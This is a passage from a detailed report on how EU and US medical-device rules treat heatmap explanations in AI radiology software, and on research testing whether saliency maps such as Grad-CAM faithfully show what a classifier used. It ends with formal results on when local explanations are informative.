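| Valid clinical association | The output is linked to a clinical condition | Research linking cloudy areas on X-rays to pneumonia | Unclear, because the patch describes the network and not the patient |
| Technical performance | The software produces the intended output accurately and reliably | Tests on stored X-rays | Depends on how the manufacturer defines the intended output |
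| Clinical performance | The output is clinically relevant when used as intended | Sensitivity and specificity in the intended patients | Needed only if the manufacturer claims a clinical benefit for the patch |

The MDCG expects separate evidence for each claimed benefit. In one of its examples, an app uses a phone's motion sensor and microphone to measure sleep quality, and also predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. Existing research supports the sleep measurements, but it doesn't establish that sleep quality predicts whether treatment will succeed. The manufacturer therefore needs to do a new study for the prediction, but it can use data it already holds.

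Valid clinical association is a poor test of a heatmap's faithfulness because it compares the output with the patient's condition, not with the network's computation. Like a plausibility review, it would count against the heatmaps that exposed flaws in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 classifiers.

Technical performance could include faithfulness, but the manufacturer can avoid having to test for it by defining the output narrowly. If the specification defines the patch as "a Grad-CAM map of the last convolutional layer", engineers only have to confirm that the program calculates the weights and totals correctly, which it can do even if the map misrepresents the classifier. If the specification defines the patch as "the regions that most influenced the result", they would need a test of faithfulness, such as an erasure test.

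The MDCG states that only features with a claimed clinical benefit need evidence of clinical performance. A manufacturer that presents the heatmap as an extra can therefore leave it out of that evidence. The guidance also allows manufacturers to validate independent software modules separately, so a company could replace its heatmap method without repeating the classifier's clinical tests. At each new release, however, it should consider whether to validate clinical performance again, and justify any decision not to.

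Even a feature with a clinical claim may not need a new trial. In another of the MDCG's examples, software finds organs in CT scans and claims to detect aneurysms, spinal fractures and liver cysts. Existing research, technical tests and a usability assessment are enough to show conformity, with a retrospective analysis where data are available. These examples are only illustrations, but a heatmap with no clinical claim is unlikely to need stronger evidence than software that claims to detect aneurysms.

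### Usability testing and follow-up after sale

The usability requirements in EU device law are the part most likely to catch a misleading heatmap, because manufacturers must reduce the risk of user error whether or not they make a claim about the feature. They usually follow the international standard IEC 62366-1, under which they identify mistakes that could cause harm, adjust the design, and then watch representative users carry out tasks with the device.

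For the pneumonia software, one task might be to open an X-ray and say what the red patch means. If five of fifteen radiologists wrongly say that it outlines the pneumonia, the manufacturer has found a problem it needs to fix.

These tests are often small. The FDA's guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. If one radiologist in ten would misread the patch, the chance that none of 15 does so is 0.9^15, or about 21%.

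A larger test would still only show whether radiologists understand what the manufacturer told them. If the manufacturer writes in the manual that the patch marks what the AI relied on, and every participant repeats this correctly, the heatmap passes even if the statement is false. The MDCG also includes user satisfaction in its definition of usability, and an attractive but unfaithful heatmap could satisfy users.

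After a device goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep collecting data through complaints, new research and, where necessary, further clinical studies. The MDCG notes that connected software makes it easier to detect systematic misuse and see how people interact with a device. For example, a manufacturer could compare how often radiologists overrule the software at hospitals that display the heatmap and at hospitals that hide it.

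Complaints are less likely to reveal an unfaithful heatmap. A radiologist who sees a plausible patch and accepts a wrong result has no reason to report the patch. If someone later discovers the error, the hospital will probably blame the classifier or the radiologist.

### What MDCG 2025-6 says about explainability

In June 2025, the MDCG (2025) and the Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of member states' representatives under the AI Act, endorsed MDCG 2025-6, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) on how device law and the AI Act apply together. A guide from the regulatory consultancy OpenRegulatory, *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), still listed the FAQ as current in August 2026. However, the FAQ gives 2 August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties, and the Digital Omnibus has since postponed that date.

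The FAQ goes further than the wording of the AI Act. It describes transparency and explainability as "not only expectations but binding obligations" for high-risk medical AI. It says manufacturers must ensure that deployers can understand the AI's "logic, limitations, and behaviour", including by providing interpretation tools. Another answer calls for designs that let deployers understand how the system reaches its outputs.

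A notified body that applied the FAQ literally would want more than error rates and a list of known weaknesses. But Article 13 of the Act refers to interpreting the output and doesn't mention understanding the logic. The FAQ also states that it is not legally binding, so it is better evidence of what regulators may ask for than of what the law requires.

The MDCG also warns against treating the AI Act's "deployer", here the hospital, as the MDR's "user", here the radiologist. If a manufacturer explained the model's logic only to the hospital's technical staff, the deployer might understand it while the radiologist saw only the patch. That would do little for the oversight Article 14 is meant to secure.

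The FAQ says that the AI Act adds validation of transparency and human oversight to the clinical evidence that device law already requires. A notified body could cite this when asking for evidence about a heatmap. However, the FAQ lets manufacturers choose their validation methods and doesn't say how to test an explanation.

The FAQ also treats human oversight as a way of controlling risk. Manufacturers should first make the design safe, then add protections such as alarms, and finally provide safety information. A manufacturer following this order would improve the heatmap or remove it before relying on a warning in the manual that heatmaps can mislead. The FAQ adds that the power to intervene can itself be dangerous, because stopping a highly autonomous surgical system at a critical moment could leave the patient at risk.

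### How software reaches the US market

Most AI radiology software enters the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already legally on the market. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the De Novo route, which creates a category that later devices can cite. The highest-risk devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a predicate.

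Under the 510(k) route, an AI device can be equivalent to a predicate device without AI. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) explains that the two must have the same intended use and that the AI must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A manufacturer could argue that its heatmap raises no different questions if the predicate had a heatmap that the FDA accepted without separate tests, but this would be harder to argue if the predicate had none.

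For radiology software, the FDA distinguishes standalone tests from reader studies. A standalone test compares the software's results with a reference standard, the best available evidence of whether each patient has the condition. A reader study compares clinicians' performance with and without the software. The FDA says reader studies are typically the main evidence for software that helps clinicians make decisions from images.

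In a typical reader study, a group of radiologists reads the same X-rays twice, once with the software and once without. The two readings are several weeks apart so the radiologists don't remember the cases. The manufacturer sets the criteria for success before the study starts, then calculates the difference in accuracy and a confidence interval to show how much of the improvement might be due to chance.

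These tests can show that a classifier is bad without explaining how it works. The FDA warns that a network may learn features peculiar to its training data, especially when different groups of patients come from different sites. Zech and colleagues found something close to this with pneumonia. The FDA therefore recommends reporting results separately for each clinical site and type of equipment. Even without a heatmap, such results could reveal that a classifier relies on one hospital's metal markers.

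But an ordinary reader study can't show whether the heatmap helps. Suppose radiologists reach an AUC of 0.80 alone and 0.86 with software that displays a percentage and a heatmap. With the percentage alone they might have reached 0.84, which would mean the heatmap helped, or 0.88, which would mean it hurt their performance. Measuring the heatmap's utility would require a third condition in which radiologists see only the percentage.

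### The nodule box and the heatmap

Lung nodule detection illustrates the difference between a tested output and an untested explanation. Suppose a company sells software that draws boxes on chest X-rays around nodules, small spots that may be cancer. It tests the software on 300 X-rays in which expert radiologists have outlined 100 nodules. The software draws 240 boxes, 90 on nodules and 150 elsewhere. It has found 90% of the nodules and made an average of 0.5 false marks per X-ray.

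The company has to decide beforehand how much a box must overlap a nodule to count as finding it. If an X-ray shows a nodule in the right lung and the software boxes a spot in the left, that is two errors, a missed nodule and a false mark.

Suppose a second company sells a classifier that gives each X-ray a single probability of containing a nodule, and adds a heatmap as an explanation. On the same X-ray, it reports 92% and colours a patch of the left lung. The standalone test records this as correct because the X-ray does contain a nodule. The misplaced patch doesn't count as an error because the company never claimed that the heatmap would show where the nodule is.

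A radiologist may read the box and the patch in much the same way, as a suggestion about where to look. Under the EU approach, the second company can avoid a localisation test by not claiming localisation, unless the notified body decides that the patch amounts to a claim or creates a risk.

US rules make this harder because they also define some categories of software by what the software does to the image. The regulation on medical image analysers (21 CFR 892.2070) covers software intended to mark, highlight or otherwise direct clinicians' attention to parts of an image that may be abnormal, and requires evidence that the device improves clinicians' performance. The regulation on triage software (21 CFR 892.2080), which moves urgent scans up the queue, covers only devices that do not mark or highlight a location in the original image. A triage product that laid a heatmap over the X-ray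 could therefore fall outside its category and need different evidence.

This treats the heatmap as a way to locate disease, so the resulting tests would measure whether it marks nodules correctly or helps radiologists. A heatmap could pass these tests without being faithful to the model.

### What the FDA recommends for explanations

On 13 June 2024, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's medicines and devices regulator published joint transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. According to MedDeviceGuide, an online guide, the principles set expectations for labelling, user interfaces and public disclosure. Under them, manufacturers should communicate a device's logic only when it is available, so the principles don't rule out a device whose logic nobody can describe.

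In its 2025 draft, the FDA deals with explanations more directly. It says that explanation tools and visualisations can make a model more transparent and increase users' confidence, but could "significantly mislead users" if manufacturers don't design and validate them well for those users. It therefore recommends that manufacturers validate them "through appropriate testing".

This is the clearest statement in the EU or US guidance that an explanation needs its own validation, but it doesn't define appropriate testing. The reference to target users suggests testing whether clinicians understand the heatmap or make better decisions with it. A manufacturer could do that without checking the heatmap's faithfulness to the model. The draft also lists greater confidence as a benefit, although confidence helps only when the output is right. Elsewhere it mentions that transparency information has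 more than doubled people's willingness to use a device, but that finding concerns trust rather than appropriate reliance.

The draft also lists heatmaps among the displays that users may be able to switch on or off, and calls for manufacturers to describe how such settings could affect decisions. These descriptions would be useful to the FDA if radiologists in the reader study saw the heatmap but a hospital later hid it, or the reverse.

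However, the FDA recommends that the label include much more evidence about the diagnosis than about the heatmap. For the diagnosis, it recommends reporting the study sites, the number of cases, the reference standard, and accuracy with confidence intervals, including results for important subgroups. For visualisations that add context to the output, it asks only for an explanation of them. A hospital could therefore learn from the label how well the manufacturer had tested the 87%, but not whether it had tested the patch.

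The draft also recommends a public summary of each submission. Its sample summary includes a model card, which is a short standard description of the device, its intended users and the evidence for it. Model cards are optional. Buyers could compare heatmaps if manufacturers reported heatmap tests in these summaries, but not if the summaries covered only diagnostic accuracy.

The FDA gave the final version of the draft guidance a low priority for fiscal 2026, placing it on its "B-list". In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The FDA (2026) has also issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, asking for views on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

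### When an explanation can take software out of FDA review

For some US software, the explanation helps determine whether device law applies. In 2016 Congress excluded certain clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 29 January 2026, replacing a version from earlier that month.

To qualify, the software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings. It must work with medical information about a patient or general medical knowledge, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

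The pneumonia classifier fails the criteria because it analyses an image, and even a perfectly faithful heatmap would not change that. But the FDA doesn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that uses clinical guidelines to propose a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings, provided it meets the other criteria and the professional reviews the result. If the software also analysed the X-ray to produce the findings, the FDA would regulate it.

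To support independent review by a professional, the guidance says the software or its labelling should describe in plain language the intended patients, the required inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and identify missing or unexpected data. The FDA adds that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient will help the professional understand the recommendation.

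Software that matches a patient's records to a treatment guideline can easily explain its recommendation, because it can show which criteria the patient met and a doctor can check them. The FDA's guidance also allows for software that uses machine learning, where a list of feature scores might look just as clear without describing the model accurately. Developers may in some cases need usability testing to show that they meet the guidance's criterion, but the guidance doesn't call for testing whether the explanation reflects how the model works. If the software qualifies, the FDA will not review it as a device, so a convincing but wrong explanation could help it avoid the review that might have found the error.

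The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because of automation bias. Professionals under time pressure are more likely to over-rely on the recommendation and unlikely to have time to review its basis. Lawyers at Covington & Burling point out that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) says the revision moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth without changing the overall approach.

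### Does it work, or can the user oversee it?

Device law mainly requires a device to be safe and achieve its intended purpose. The AI Act also requires that people can interpret the device's output and oversee its use. The two sets of requirements overlap in usability testing, but a device could do well on one and badly on the other.

Suppose radiologists detect more pneumonia with the software even though its heatmap colours parts of the lung at random, because the benefit of the percentage it displays outweighs any harm from the heatmap. A reader study would support the device's intended purpose, but a notified body could still object to the misleading heatmap under Article 14 of the AI Act.

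The opposite could happen with a model of three simple rules that misses half of all pneumonias. A radiologist could follow every step and know when to overrule it, but the manufacturer would struggle to show a clinical benefit.

The device-law question is easier to answer with evidence, because a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, so researchers can measure how often radiologists get it right. That question also concerns what matters most to the patient. But an average improvement in accuracy doesn't show whether to trust the 87% on a particular X-ray, which is the judgement the AI Act's oversight rules are meant to support.

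Once the AI Act's duties apply, the EU's single assessment will have to cover both questions, unless the pending reform exempts medical devices from them. The closest binding US requirement is that labelling must enable a licensed practitioner to use the device safely and for its intended purpose. An FDA reviewer could use that rule to challenge a misleading description of a heatmap, but only the non-binding draft specifically recommends validating explanations.

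## Do heatmaps on medical images show what the model used?

Some heatmap methods respond to what a network has learned, but no test can yet confirm that the heatmap for a particular X-ray is accurate. Grad-CAM has one of the better records. Its maps change when researchers erase what a network has learned, so they depend on the network in some way. But they often miss findings that radiologists can locate, and in a test from November 2026 they looked about as sensible when the network was wrong as when it was right.

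Researchers have mainly tested heatmaps in five ways: scrambling the network, retraining it, comparing the heatmaps with radiologists' outlines, covering parts of the image, and planting a false clue. Any of these might count as the "appropriate testing" that the FDA's draft leaves undefined.

The tests matter most when a network has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. Training adjusts a network to match its labels using any feature that helps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped around it. Doctors often drain the air through a chest tube, so a tube on the X-ray implies a pneumothorax. A network that looked for tubes could score well in testing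 and still miss untreated patients.

### Scrambling the network's weights

If a heatmap reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In a weight randomisation test, researchers replace the trained weights with random numbers, usually layer by layer from the output backwards, and redraw the heatmap at each stage. Once all the weights are random, a network trained to recognise pneumonia can no longer do so. If its heatmap still highlights the same area of the right lung, the highlighting depends little on what the network learned.

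Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried this in 17 stages on a network that recognises everyday objects, and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and clothing. Grad-CAM's maps changed, and so did maps of the plain gradient, which show how much a small change in each pixel would alter the score. Maps from two other methods hardly changed. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back to the pixels, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that result by a Grad-CAM map.

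The methods that failed produced crisp outlines much like those of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. The researchers warned against judging heatmaps by eye because the outline of a bird looks like a good explanation of the answer "bird".

Another test used networks trained on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the network had not learned to recognise digits.

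A failure in these tests is more informative than a pass. A program that used the weights only to generate a random pattern would pass, because new weights would give a new pattern. Within a year, *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed a method that passed.

The result can also depend on details of the test. Adebayo and colleagues measured similarity in several ways, and Grad-CAM scored about as high as the two failing methods on one of them, the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures. Experimenters can draw new random weights or, as *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes, shuffle the trained ones. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the randomisation technique affects the outcome.

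Arun and colleagues ran the same test on eight heatmap methods, using networks trained on 8,646 X-rays for pneumothorax and 12,039 for pneumonia. A method passed if scrambling the network's weights changed its heatmaps at least as much as heatmaps normally differ between two patients. Five methods failed on pneumothorax and two on pneumonia. Grad-CAM passed on both, but so did Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test in 2018. A manufacturer that could choose its own version of the test might therefore find one that its method passes.

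### Retraining the network

Two networks of the same design, trained on the same X-rays from different random starting points, usually perform about equally well. Researchers can give both the same X-ray and compare the heatmaps. The comparison matters to hospitals because a software update could change which area the heatmap highlights without changing the model's output.

Arun and colleagues scored the similarity of such heatmaps with SSIM, where 1 means identical, and set 0.5 as the minimum acceptable score. Grad-CAM fell below it on pneumothorax but passed on pneumonia. XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable method, with 0.64 on pneumothorax and 0.84 on pneumonia. Two networks trained directly to outline pneumothorax agreed far better, at 0.98.

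This tests stability. Two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different features, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. XRAI's result also shows that high repeatability is not enough. The method failed weight randomisation on both datasets, so its maps may have agreed partly because they depended so little on what either network had learned.

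### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

In the most common test, radiologists outline the abnormality and researchers measure how well the heatmap matches the outline. One measure is the hit rate, the share of cases in which the heatmap's hottest point falls inside the outline. Another is intersection over union, which divides the area shared by the heatmap's highlighted patch and the outline by the total area they cover. If each covers 100 squares and they share 50, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

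Arun and colleagues scored how well eight heatmap methods located disease, pixel by pixel, with 1 as a perfect score. For pneumothorax, the best method, XRAI, scored 0.224, while a network trained to draw outlines scored 0.404. They also averaged all the outlines in their training and validation data into a single picture and used it for every patient, which scored 0.142. For both pneumothorax and pneumonia, XRAI did significantly better than this picture, but the other seven methods, including Grad-CAM, did not.

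Radiologists don't draw identical outlines either, so a fair comparison needs a human score. For *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), Saporta, Gui and colleagues had two radiologists draw reference outlines for ten kinds of finding and three others mark the same X-rays independently. All seven heatmap methods matched the reference outlines less closely than the three radiologists did. Grad-CAM trailed them most on small findings and complicated shapes, and its maps were more accurate when the network was more confident. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* described the heatmaps as promising but not ready for clinical use.

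Even these scores may overstate how well heatmaps locate disease, because many findings usually appear in the same part of the image. An enlarged heart, for instance, is always near the middle. Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, turned heatmaps into boxes and then moved each box without changing its size, for example to the centre of the image. If the moved box scores as well as the original, the original score is not evidence that the heatmap located this patient's disease.

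For enlarged hearts, a fixed box met the lenient overlap standard every time. On the other seven findings in the main dataset, Grad-CAM and class activation mapping reliably beat the moved box on only two to four. On Saporta and colleagues' images, they did so on two or three. Radiologists beat their own moved boxes on four to seven findings, depending on the scoring rules, so the test is hard but can be passed.

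### Why a good match does not prove faithfulness

An overlap score has the same weakness as a plausibility rating, because a faithful heatmap gets a low score when the classifier uses a shortcut. If a classifier detects a pneumothorax from the chest tube used to treat it, for example, a faithful heatmap will highlight the tube, which may lie mostly outside the radiologist's outline of the pneumothorax.

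| | Heatmap marks the collapsed lung | Heatmap marks the tube |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier uses the lung** | Faithful, high overlap | Unfaithful, low overlap |
| **Classifier uses the tube** | Unfaithful, high overlap | Faithful, low overlap |

High overlap is therefore good evidence of faithfulness only if the developer already knows that the classifier uses the lung, which is usually what the heatmap is meant to show. Low overlap is ambiguous too, because the classifier may be using something other than the lung, or the heatmap may be misrepresenting what the classifier uses.

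In Qiu's experiments, maps that contained no information about the classifier matched radiologists' boxes about as well as the classifier's own heatmaps did. Qiu made these maps with a separate network trained without any diagnoses. They marked places where an X-ray looked unusual compared with the same places on 1,000 others. Averaged across eight findings, they met the lenient overlap standard 50% of the time, compared with 48% for class activation mapping and 53% for Grad-CAM.

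### Covering parts of the image

An erasure test measures faithfulness more directly, because it shows how the classifier's score changes when part of the image is erased. In a finer version, researchers cover one square of the image at a time and check whether the score falls most for the squares that the heatmap ranks highest.

Qiu applied this test to the two standard heatmaps and to a new one, PACE, made by multiplying a class activation map by the map of unusual places. PACE matched the radiologists best, meeting the overlap standard on 64% of all boxes, compared with 57% for Grad-CAM, so a developer who chose a method by overlap alone would have picked it. But PACE was the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered parts of the image.

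Qiu also discusses an earlier study of medical vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text. In six of its seven tests, the areas that the models' attention maps highlighted tended to have smaller measured effects. The study's positive controls, cases where a map should agree with the measured effects, used Grad-CAM on two ordinary convolutional networks. This is some of the better evidence for Grad-CAM, though it applies only to networks of that type.

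The test has its own weaknesses. A grey square over a lung makes the image unlike any in the network's training data, so the score may fall because of the square itself. Also, if both lungs are cloudy and either would be enough for a diagnosis of pneumonia, covering one barely changes the 87%, even though the network uses both. Replacing the region with realistic content, as DeGrave and colleagues did with side markers, avoids the first problem but not the second.

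### Planting a shortcut

Nobody knows for certain what the right heatmap for an ordinary network would look like. Researchers can plant a shortcut in the training images so that they know what it should highlight. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) took hand X-rays sorted by bone age, added a hospital tag, "MGH", to those of children before puberty, and trained networks on the altered images.

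To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, the researchers added the tag to X-rays from other age groups. They counted a network as relying on the tag if its answer switched to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if it switched less than 10% of the time. They repeated the experiment with stripes or a blurred background instead of the tag, and on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The four heatmap methods they tested worked at the level of single pixels and did not include Grad-CAM.

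When the network relied on the tag and the hand X-ray contained one, the heatmaps resembled an ideal map marking only the tag, with SSIM scores of 0.65 to 0.81. But normal networks, which ignored the tag, also produced heatmaps that resembled the ideal map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur. Some real shortcuts are just as hard to see, and the paper mentions a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner.

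A developer who doesn't suspect the tag might look only at X-rays without one. To test this case, the researchers compared heatmaps from normal and shortcut-using networks on untagged hand X-rays. They concluded that the maps would not reveal the problem, but their results are less clear. Guided Backpropagation's maps were very similar, at 0.75, while the other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity by the researchers' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, although a developer with only one network would have nothing to compare them with.

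*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion. It proposes another way to measure whether explanations differ between networks with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may be able to reveal shortcuts nobody suspected.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), the median rating for a classifier that relied on a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with a heatmap. The heatmap median stayed at 3 even when the researchers had warned participants about possible shortcuts. The heatmaps seem to have made people more hesitant without leading them to reject the classifier. Only a concept-based explanation combined with a warning lowered the median to 2. Because the participants were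 judging dog-breed classifiers, the result is only indirect evidence about radiologists.

### What the 2025 and 2026 tests add

Newer tests include vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and learn to combine information from them. They also check whether a heatmap can reveal that a particular result is wrong, which is closer to the hospital's concern.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a transformer and a convolutional network of CheXNet's design on X-rays from the NIH, then tested both on 25,554 X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. Grad-CAM heatmaps passed the weight randomisation test on both networks, meaning that they changed when the network's weights were randomised. On Saporta and colleagues' benchmark, the heatmap's hottest point fell inside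 the outline of the finding 57.5% of the time with the convolutional network and 38.1% with the transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists.

The researchers then calculated how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the heat inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the heat, $E$ is 1.5. An evenly spread heatmap scores 1. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive findings were false, so there were many errors to detect. But with the convolutional network, the typical score was between 1.55 and 1.67 whether the findings were right or wrong.

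The score was no better than chance at telling correct findings from incorrect ones at the NIH (AUC 0.48) and Stanford (0.49), though it reached 0.62 in Hanoi. The network's confidence, measured by how far its output exceeded the threshold for a positive finding, did better at all three sites, with AUCs of 0.61 to 0.69. Adding the heatmap score to a confidence-based error detector never raised the AUC by more than 0.011, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. More concentrated heatmaps were slightly more likely to accompany errors at the training hospital, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct findings.

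Chapagai and colleagues suggest that plausible heatmaps accompany errors because a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, just as it does when the network is correct. A faithful heatmap could therefore look reassuring on a wrong result. Their score is crude because it can't distinguish the left lung from the right, and they did not test whether radiologists would notice more.

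The transformer results suggest that evidence about a heatmap method from one type of network doesn't apply to another. Grad-CAM's maps for the transformer were nearly uniform and agreed poorly with those from LIME and SHAP. The researchers also cite work on lung CT scans in which Grad-CAM was less faithful for transformers than for convolutional networks. A manufacturer that replaced its network with a transformer would need to test its heatmaps again.

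Three-dimensional scans add a difficulty because the heatmap has to highlight the right slice as well as the right spot. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which method had produced them. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The transformer's attention maps did better, but the review again tested only whether the maps located the lesion, not whether they showed what the model used.

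### What developers usually test

Developers often rely on much simpler checks. For PulmoX-Net, clinicians rated the plausibility of 100 heatmaps, all from X-rays the network had classified correctly. The network got 89.23% of 1,347 test X-rays right, so its developers could have included some of the about 145 errors as well. The reviewers noted that nine of the heatmaps focused on visible artefacts. These nine may be the most useful, because the network could have reached the right answer for the wrong reason, but on a plausibility scale they only receive lower marks. Covering or replacing the artefacts would have shown whether the network depended on them.

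Other developers measure how closely heatmaps overlap with radiologists' outlines. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average intersection over union of 0.72 for Grad-CAM maps on 912 images, with the hottest point inside the outline 91% of the time. This is far better than the chest X-ray scores and supports using the maps to locate tumours, but it can't show that the network based its diagnosis on the highlighted areas. In *An explainable ResNet50-BiLSTM-attention framework with spatial token modeling and imbalance-aware learning*, which grades knee arthritis, two radiologists rated 150 of the images. The paper more cautiously acknowledges that heatmaps alone do not establish clinical correctness.

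### How heatmaps have exposed shortcuts

Heatmaps have still helped developers find real faults, including models' reliance on side markers in the X-rays studied by Zech and colleagues and by DeGrave and colleagues. Adebayo and colleagues recount a well-known earlier case in which LIME showed that a network identified wolves by the snow behind them.

A developer can look through hundreds of heatmaps, form a suspicion about what the model uses, and test it by altering the images, as DeGrave and colleagues did. If the suspicion is wrong, the developer has only run an extra experiment. A radiologist with one X-ray and one heatmap can't run that test. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 results support developers using heatmaps this way to find visible shortcuts, provided they examine images that contain the suspected feature and draw the heatmap for the diagnosis linked to that feature.

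Heatmaps are less useful for showing that a network has no shortcuts. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averaged the Grad-CAM maps of two batches of 200 chest X-rays and concluded that its model generally focused on the lungs and ignored possible shortcuts at the borders. But a marker that dominated ten maps in a batch of 200 would contribute only 5% to the average and could easily go unnoticed. Scanner traces like those Zech and colleagues found across most of the image would be even harder to spot, because the heatmap could highlight the lungs even if the model was using those traces.

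## Can any explanation of a complex model be guaranteed to inform?

Some explanations can be guaranteed to inform, but usually only if they cover more than the single case they explain. Mathematicians have proved that the most common kinds of explanation, given on their own, may reveal nothing about how a complex model treats other cases. An explanation does reveal this if the recipient knows that the model is simple or smooth enough, or if the developer has checked that the explanation holds across a range of similar cases.

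Experiments on heatmaps test only particular methods on particular networks, so they can't rule out that a better method would pass. The proofs cover whole families of explanations and assume that the software calculates each one perfectly. Most of this work concerns tables of measurements, such as age and blood pressure, where SHAP and counterfactuals are common.

### What "informative" means

Suppose a model predicts pneumonia from a patient's temperature. At 38°C its score is 0.40, and the explanation provided is that the score is rising there by 0.10 per degree. If the doctor knows the model is a straight line, she can work out that the score at 39°C is 0.50. If the model could be any smooth curve, that slope might hold only between 37.99°C and 38.01°C, and the score at 39°C could be anything.

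Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, turn this idea into a definition. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the functions that the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. Let $f$ be the real model, $x_0$ the case, and $E(f,x_0)$ the explanation. Two sets then matter:

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F} : g(x_0) = f(x_0)\}$$

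$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}} = \{g \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}} : E(g,x_0) = E(f,x_0)\}$$

One set contains every candidate model that makes the same prediction for a given case. A second contains only those that would also have received the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first.

Both sets are usually infinite, so counting their members wouldn't help. The researchers use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can fit random noise. They draw $n$ cases $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the population and toss a coin to give each a label $\sigma_i$ of +1 or −1. They then find the function in the set that matches the labels best, and average the result over all possible draws:

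$$R_n(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sup_{g \in \mathcal{F}} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i\, g(x_i)\right]$$

If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a set of functions that can match any labels has complexity 1. A set with only one function has complexity 0, because a fixed function matches coin tosses only by luck. The explanation is informative when $R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}) < R_n(\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}})$. For the straight-line model, the slope leaves only one candidate, so the complexity drops to 0.

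Informativeness is a different requirement from faithfulness. A program that "explained" a score of 0.40 by repeating the number would be perfectly faithful but would rule out no candidates. A plausible story made up without looking at the model would also rule out none. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary, since a better display can't add information that the explanation lacks, but not as sufficient.

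### Why a gradient can leave everything open

A gradient explanation, such as the plain-gradient heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested, measures how much a model's output would change if each input rose slightly. Günther and colleagues prove that such an explanation is uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, meaning any function that has a gradient everywhere.

The proof constructs a function that matches $f$ near the patient $x_0$ but matches another function $g$ on all $n$ randomly drawn cases. Here $g$ can be any function that makes the same prediction as $f$ for $x_0$. None of the random cases will coincide exactly with $x_0$, so a small enough ball around $x_0$ contains none of them. The new function equals $f$ in the inner half of the ball, equals $g$ everywhere outside the ball, and joins the two smoothly in between.

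The new function has the same gradient as $f$ at $x_0$, so it receives the same explanation. It also has the same outputs as $g$ on all $n$ random cases. The second set can therefore fit noise as well as the first, and the complexity doesn't fall. In principle, two classifiers could both output 87% for an X-ray and have the same gradient heatmap, even if only one of them relied on side markers in other X-rays.

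The trick fails if the gradient can't change too quickly. If it changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

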